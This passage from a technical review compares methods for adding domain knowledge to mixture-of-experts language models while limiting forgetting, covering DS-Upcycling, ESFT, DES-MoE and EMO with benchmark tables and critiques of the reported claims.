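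Most of the protection against losing general ability seems to come from freezing the original weights. Ordinary upcycling with copied experts left Llama's general score at 52.8. Freezing everything except the two new experts and a trained router raised it to 64.3, and updating only one expert at a time raised it to 68.8. The first step also changed the router's starting point, but the ablation suggests that change had little effect.

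A bad router can cause forgetting by itself, even when the original weights are frozen. Zhou and colleagues froze a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights, added five experts, and trained the new parts on 24 billion tokens of Greek, Hungarian and Turkish. The average score in English, Chinese and Spanish fell from 54.0 to 47.1. They then trained only the router on a small sample of old and new languages, with a penalty of −log p on old-language text, where p is the weight given to the original expert. This raised the score to 52.1. The same training without the penalty raised it to 51.3, so most of the recovery came from training the router on some old-language text.

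This penalty has the same form as the general-text half of Cao and colleagues' loss. Their model needed the penalty less, perhaps partly because it has fewer experts. A router that picks two experts at random includes the original one 67% of the time when there are three experts, but only 33% of the time when there are six.

### How accurate is the routing?

Cao and colleagues count a routing decision as correct if the matching expert is one of the two selected. After fine-tuning, DS-Upcycling's routing accuracy was 98.1% on legal text and 95.4% on medical text with Llama, and 91.4% and 89.9% with Qwen. On general text it was 100% with both models.

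The paper contrasts these figures with accuracies of 43 to 70% for ordinary upcycling on legal and medical text. Random selection would score 67%, so the version with copied experts, at 64 to 70%, had learned almost nothing about the fields. The other three versions scored between 43 and 58%. They selected the general expert for over 99% of general text. If they selected it as often for legal and medical text, only one place was left for either the legal or the medical expert, and choosing between those two at random would score 50%.

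High accuracy on this measure shows that the right expert runs, but that expert's output could still receive very little weight. Continued training can also make routing less accurate. With Qwen, routing accuracy on medical text fell from 97.7% to 89.9% during fine-tuning.

### Did full fine-tuning get a fair test?

Most methods used a peak learning rate of 0.00005. For full fine-tuning and ordinary upcycling, Cao and colleagues kept this rate for legal training but cut it to a tenth for medical training, because early trials at the higher rate had gone badly. The best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so the same rate is likely to harm full fine-tuning more than adapter training.

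Joshi and colleagues show how much the learning rate and batch size could matter. They trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 128 examples, the MMLU score rose by 9.3 points, but the average on other tests fell by 33.0. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, the MMLU score rose by 12.1 points and the average on other tests rose by 0.6. Much of Llama's 16-point loss in Cao and colleagues' comparison may therefore have been avoidable without a new architecture.

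A lower learning rate can sometimes do more harm, though. In the 2026 study *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, one pass through the training data lowered the IFEval score of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights from 64.2 to 54.3 at a learning rate of 0.00005, and to 40.5 at 0.00001.

Law may also be harder than other subjects for a model to learn without losing general ability. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on American bar exam questions, the setting with the best balance raised the legal score by 23.3 points and lowered general scores by 9.9. When they limited the general loss to two points, the legal gain fell to 7.3 points. However, Niklaus and colleagues tuned several sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model, on LawInstruct and found that MMLU scores did not fall at any size.

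Cao and colleagues do not state which field came first in training. If medicine came first, the fully fine-tuned Llama may have learned it and then lost it during legal training. If medicine came second, training on 393,000 medical examples at the lower rate did not repair the damage. Reversing the order would help to tell these problems apart. The order should matter less for DS-Upcycling, which trains its experts separately, but training on either field still updates the same router.

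### What short tests can miss

In nine of the ten general tests, the model only has to choose between given answers. In the tenth, it has to supply the last word of a passage. None of the tests requires it to work through a calculation, write a program or follow instructions in a long reply.

Joshi and colleagues found that short tests can miss most of the forgetting. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B for the bar exam, its score fell by only 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.1 on HellaSwag, which are both multiple-choice. But it fell from 72.3 to 52.9 on MATH, where the model has to write out a solution, and from 73.3 to 50.4 on IFEval. DS-Upcycling may forget less because its original weights are frozen, but its rise from 68.0 to 70.1 on short tests does not establish that.

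Law and medicine are also an easy test for a router because there are only two fields and their vocabularies are distinctive. The vocabularies of law, tax and company finance overlap. With ten fields, the router would have to choose the right expert from eleven, and two random picks would include it only 18% of the time. A question about medical negligence might need both the legal and the medical expert, but the router's training penalises that combination.

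### Memory and later additions

Each new field makes the model larger. Given Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions, a feedforward layer has about 176 million weights. Each field needs one copy of the layer in each of 16 blocks, which adds about 2.8 billion weights. Two fields take the model from 8 billion weights to almost 14 billion, and ten would take it to about 36 billion. As with FlexOlmo, adding a field doesn't increase the number of weights each token uses, which here is about 10.8 billion. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing or pruning the experts after training.

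The router must also learn to send text from the new field, but not the old ones, to the new expert. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this without gradient training. The method uses ridge regression to calculate the router's weights directly from running totals of each field's vectors. To add chemistry, for example, a developer adds the totals for chemistry text and solves for the weights again.

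*MASKerade* (2026) reduces storage by representing each expert as a mask of ones and zeros over a single frozen feedforward layer. A mask needs one bit per weight, while a full copy normally needs 16. For a model of Llama's size with half its blocks converted, that would reduce the storage for each field from about 5.6 gigabytes to 0.35. But a mask can only switch off weights the model already has, which may limit how much new legal or medical knowledge it can add.

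## Training selected experts in a model that is already a mixture

Cao and colleagues knew which expert handled law because they had made it. Many developers now start from a model that is already a mixture, with dozens or hundreds of experts in every block. Nobody assigned those experts to subjects, so the developer must first find out which ones the model uses for a domain, and can then train those and freeze everything else without making the model any larger. The risk is that the model also uses these experts for other kinds of text, so training them changes how it handles that text too.

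### How ESFT chooses experts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT) in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*. They tested it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 15.7-billion-weight model from their employer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each mixture layer has 64 routed experts and two shared ones. Each token uses six of the routed experts and both shared ones.

To find the relevant experts, the researchers run 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens from the training data through the model. They then score each routed expert in one of two ways. The gate score is the average weight that the router gives the expert, counting zero for tokens that don't use it. The token score is the expert's share of all the router's choices:

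rᵢ = (1/T) Σ 1[token t uses expert i] / K

Here T is the number of tokens, K is the number of experts chosen per token, and the bracketed term is 1 if the token uses the expert and 0 if it doesn't. In each layer, ESFT selects experts from the highest score downwards until their total reaches a threshold of 0.2 for the token score or 0.1 for the gate score. If the top token scores are 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.04, the first three add up to 0.21, so ESFT trains those three. The other experts, the shared experts, the router and the attention layers stay frozen.

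ESFT trained an average of 2 to 15 experts per layer, depending on the task. With the token score, these experts account for about a fifth of the router's choices on the domain's text, and frozen experts handle the rest. The router can still send any token to any expert, so general text sometimes passes through trained experts.

ESFT overwrites the experts it trains, so restoring the original model requires a saved copy of their original weights. The developer can also store the trained experts for each task separately. These took up about 3 gigabytes per task, compared with 28.6 for a fully fine-tuned model. *ExpertWeave* (2025) treats such sets of experts as adapters for a shared base model.

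### What ESFT learned and kept

The researchers trained separate models on mathematics, code and four tasks that the base model did badly. The four tasks were turning Chinese commands for home appliances into structured data, summarising customer service calls, predicting legal judgments and translating Cherokee into English. With each method, they trained once on an equal mixture of task data and general data, and once on task data alone.

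| Method | Tasks, mixed data | General tests, mixed data | Tasks, task data only | General tests, task data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.6 | 62.4 | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 44.9 | 59.1 | 47.1 | 55.0 |
| ESFT, token score | 49.4 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| ESFT, gate score | 50.2 | 60.6 | 49.7 | 62.2 |

ESFT nearly matched full fine-tuning on the target tasks and preserved more of the model's general ability. When trained only on task data, the model scored within 0.2 points of the base model on the general tests. BAR's experts, by contrast, lost much of their chat ability when trained without general data.

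Another test shows retention more clearly. It measured performance on mathematics and code after training on the four unfamiliar tasks without general data. The base model averaged 40.5. Full fine-tuning lowered this to 31.5 and LoRA to 28.1, while both versions of ESFT stayed above 39.

Some of ESFT's advantage may come from its learning rate, which was 0.00001, compared with 0.00003 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for LoRA. The researchers chose these rates by a search, but they don't report how much full fine-tuning forgets at ESFT's lower rate. The low LoRA rank is less of a problem, because on mathematics they tried ranks up to 512 and ESFT still scored higher on both the task and the general tests.

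The average task score depends heavily on the appliance commands, where full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 16.8 to 78.8. That task accounts for about 45% of full fine-tuning's average gain. On code, no method improved much on the base model when half the data was general.

### How much the choice of experts matters

To test the relevance scores, Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen experts with the same number of random ones. The average task score fell by 2.8 points for the token version and 4.4 for the gate version. Most of the drop came from translation, and without it the average losses were about 1.4 and 2.2 points. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) found a similar gap when it added LoRA adapters to some of the experts in OLMoE, an open mixture from Ai2. Accuracy on GSM8K was 30.4% with adapters on the 16 most-used experts per layer and 27.9% with adapters on 16 random ones. Adapters on only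 the eight most-used experts gave 29.1%.

Relevance scores therefore help a model learn the task. They may also protect general ability, but the DeepSeek comparison doesn't establish this because it includes only task scores for the random experts. In another test, the researchers trained only the two shared experts in each layer, which every token uses. The model scored 47.4 on the tasks and 61.2 on the general tests, close to the 49.4 and 61.5 that ESFT achieved with three times as many trainable weights. If avoiding the experts used by general text were the main way to protect general ability, training the shared experts should have damaged it far more.

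In *From Experts to Sub-experts*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ESFT on OLMoE while developing a rival method. They trained on six domains, including medicine, scientific papers and questions about tables.

| Method | Trained domains | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE before training | 36.4 | 47.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.9 | 36.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| ESFT | 43.4 | 46.2 |
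| Sub-expert tuning | 46.6 | 46.0 |

ESFT again caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but it produced only about half the gain, compared with more than 90% in the DeepSeek experiment. It produced as much gain as LoRA and caused less forgetting.

A feedforward expert contains hundreds or thousands of channels, the individual numbers in its middle layer, and most respond weakly to any given task. Tan and colleagues' own method trains only the groups of channels that respond most strongly, in the experts that the router uses most. It trained fewer weights than ESFT, but the model learned more and its general ability was almost the same.

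Selecting experts may be unnecessary if the change to each one is small enough. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, trained three newer mixtures on mathematics and on commands for appliances. With rank-1 LoRA on the weights of every expert, the average task score was 68.5%, while MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 points and IFEval fell by 1.4. Adapting only the attention layers gave a task score of 61.7%, and MMLU-Pro fell by 10.4 points and IFEval by 7.9. The study didn't include ESFT, but it suggests that training experts instead of attention layers protects a mixture's general ability, even without selecting among them.

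The same study found that the load-balancing penalty can interfere with domain training because it pushes the router to spread a narrow domain over all the experts. The strongest penalty lowered the average task score to 58.6% and the IFEval score by 8.5 points.

### DES-MoE: one model for several domains

ESFT produces a separate set of trained experts for each task. *Dynamic Expert Specialization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DES-MoE, a method for training a single model to handle all six of the DeepSeek tasks. DES-MoE changes the router, keeps a continually updated map from domains to experts, and freezes more of the model as training proceeds.

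The new router is a small network with two layers, which replaces the original router's single matrix. Its training loss has two parts:

L = λ L_distil + (1 − λ) L_task

L_distil is the KL divergence between the original router's probabilities for the experts and the new router's, so it penalises the new router for departing from the original. This is distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another. L_task is the ordinary loss on the domain data. The weight λ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over training, so it is 0.6 after 40% of the steps.

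Li and colleagues write that the new router starts with the original router's behaviour because they copy the old weights into its second layer. But the first layer is randomly initialised, so the copied weights wouldn't reproduce the original choices. The new router presumably has to learn those choices through the distillation loss.

The map records how often each domain's tokens use each expert. For any domain, DES-MoE trains every expert that is used at least 60% as often as that domain's most-used expert. If the most-used expert processes half of the legal tokens, a batch of legal text updates every expert that processes at least 30% of them. DES-MoE recalculates the map during training. When two domains rely heavily on the same expert, it copies that expert so that each domain can have its own.

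Training has three phases.

| Part of training | What can change |
|---|---|
| First 20% | Router and shared layers, such as attention |
| 20% to 70% | Router and the current domain's experts |
| Last 30% | The current domain's experts |

This schedule follows the paper's equation, but in the caption to its diagram the experts are also trainable in the opening phase. If the equation is right, DES-MoE changes the shared layers early on, so restoring the base model requires a complete saved copy. The router also freezes while λ is still 0.3, so it never trains on the task loss alone.

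### The claim of 89% less forgetting

The table compares models trained on all six domains together.

| Method | Tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6 | 55.5 |
| LoRA | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| ESFT, gate score | 47.7 | 59.0 |
| DES-MoE | 51.6 | 62.4 |

DES-MoE improved more on the tasks than the other methods and had the same average general score as the base model. Each of the seven general scores stayed within 0.7 points of its original value. DES-MoE also scored slightly higher on the tasks than six separate ESFT models, which averaged 50.2.

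According to the abstract, DES-MoE reduces forgetting by 89% compared with full fine-tuning as the number of domains grows from two to six. To measure this, Li and colleagues started with mathematics and code, added one domain at a time, and trained on the combined data at each step. The average score on the seven general tests fell from 61.7 with two domains to 55.5 with six under full fine-tuning, but only from 62.5 to 62.4 under DES-MoE.

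The paper doesn't show how it arrived at 89% less forgetting, but its scores would support a larger figure. A loss of 0.1 points instead of 6.2 is a 98% reduction, or 100% if losses are measured from the base model's score of 62.4. For the reduction to be 89%, DES-MoE would have to lose about 0.7 points.

The experiment also doesn't test adding domains one after another, since each model trains on all its domains together. A developer who adds law a year after medicine may no longer have the medical data.

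The map seems to provide most of the protection. Removing it lowered the general score to 55.6, about the same as with full fine-tuning, while removing the new router lowered the score to 59.8. Adding the new router to ordinary ESFT made both task and general scores worse, so the router helps only in combination with the other parts.

The abstract's claim of 68% faster training is harder to interpret. DES-MoE took 54.0 minutes and full fine-tuning took 171.8, almost exactly six times the 28.5 minutes that full fine-tuning took for one task in the DeepSeek paper. ESFT needed 67.5 minutes for the combined data, much less than six separate runs. The comparison may therefore be between one DES-MoE run and the total time of six full fine-tuning runs.

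Li and colleagues tested only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and their method needs a domain label for every training example. They acknowledge that it may work poorly when domains are very similar, because the map would then assign them the same experts.

### Do experts in ordinary mixtures specialise by subject?

Selective training works best if a domain relies on experts that other text seldom uses. The DeepSeek researchers found that two samples from the same task shared nearly all of their six most-used experts per layer, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

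However, those tasks differ in more than subject, since three are in Chinese, one is in Cherokee, and several require answers in an unusual format. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* identifies the neurons, or channels, that matter most for different kinds of text, and shows that format alone can change them substantially. Two samples with the same subject and format shared 61 to 67% of these neurons on average. When one sample was multiple-choice and the other required written answers, they shared only 35%.

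Other evidence suggests that most experts are far from subject specialists. *RouterInterp* identifies the 20 features that best predict when a model will use each expert. A feature here is a recurring pattern in the model's internal vectors, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. The paper sorts these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had one subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group, while 20 random features would cover about 17 groups. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each expert's features covered 11.3 groups on average. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than a random set, but the expert still handles many unrelated things.

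Some experts do specialise in particular domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examined six mixture-of-experts models and found that 13 to 23% of experts contained a disproportionate share of the neurons important to only one domain. The router sent these experts a larger share of that domain's text than of other text, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3 but less than 4 in the older Qwen1.5 mixture. Selective training may therefore suit some models much better than others.

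*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains why subject and word form can both affect which experts a token goes to. A router multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. In early layers, the vector mostly reflects the word itself, and in later ones it depends more on the surrounding text. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used many of the same experts in everyday text and in code at the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. But in some models, unrelated texts used almost identical experts in the deepest layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a similar progression from word parts and grammar in earlier layers to subject knowledge in deeper ones, with some of the last experts enforcing format.

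Some subjects are easier than others to isolate in a few experts. *DBES* (2026) found that code used the most concentrated set of experts in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. Medicine was moderately concentrated, and science was spread fairly evenly across experts. Choosing a few experts for science would therefore miss more of the relevant computation than choosing the same number for code.

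The load-balancing penalty used in pretraining may be one reason for the mixing. If the penalty applies to a small batch with only a few documents, the router has to spread each document, and therefore each subject, over many experts to keep their use even.

### EMO: grouping experts by document during pretraining

EMO, by Wang and colleagues at Berkeley and Ai2, addresses this mixing during pretraining by choosing one pool of experts for each document, so it doesn't need the source labels that DEMix uses. It relies on the fact that a document usually stays within one domain. Suppose a layer has four experts, the document's pool contains experts 1 and 2, and a token gives the four experts probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. An ordinary router would give expert 3 the most weight. EMO removes experts 3 and 4 and rescales the others to 0.33 and 0.67. Over many documents, the same groups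 of experts keep training on similar text.

Getting this to work well took two changes. The first was to apply the load-balancing penalty across many documents at once, so different documents could use different experts while overall use stayed even. The second was to choose a new pool size at random for each document, from eight experts to all of them. A model trained only with pools of 32 worked well with 32 experts but worse with more or fewer.

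EMO has 14 billion weights, of which about one billion are active per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. In an ordinary mixture of the same size trained on the same data, most pairs of web topics used similar experts, with a cosine similarity above 0.6. In EMO, the similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. Tokens that used similar experts in EMO came from subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews.

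The researchers chose which experts to keep for a subject by ranking them by average routing probability on a few examples. EMO's score on exam questions fell by about 1 percentage point when they kept a quarter of the experts and by about 3 when they kept an eighth. The ordinary mixture's score fell by about 10 and 15 points. With all its experts, the ordinary mixture scored 42.4 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so a 10-point drop there would remove more than half of its margin over guessing.

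The table shows EMO's MMLU scores in more detail and includes an ordinary mixture that used document pools only for a final 50 billion tokens of training.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Ordinary mixture, pools added late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Late training made the ordinary mixture partly modular, which could help developers who already have a large model. But its experts worked less well in small groups than EMO's.

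The document pools slightly reduce performance when the whole model runs. EMO scored 57.9 on five tests of written answers and 12.0 on GSM8K, while the ordinary mixture scored 59.7 and 13.9. Small groups of experts also perform poorly on broad material. On the miscellaneous questions in MMLU, subsets of 8 and 32 experts from a shorter training run did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. The main averages exclude these questions.

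These tests measure the abilities a model keeps when a developer deletes experts, which is different from forgetting after domain training. Wang and colleagues made one preliminary attempt to connect the two. They fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it didn't perform as well as the separate group. They didn't report the full model's scores on other subjects, so it is unknown whether EMO's clearer division of labour reduces forgetting.
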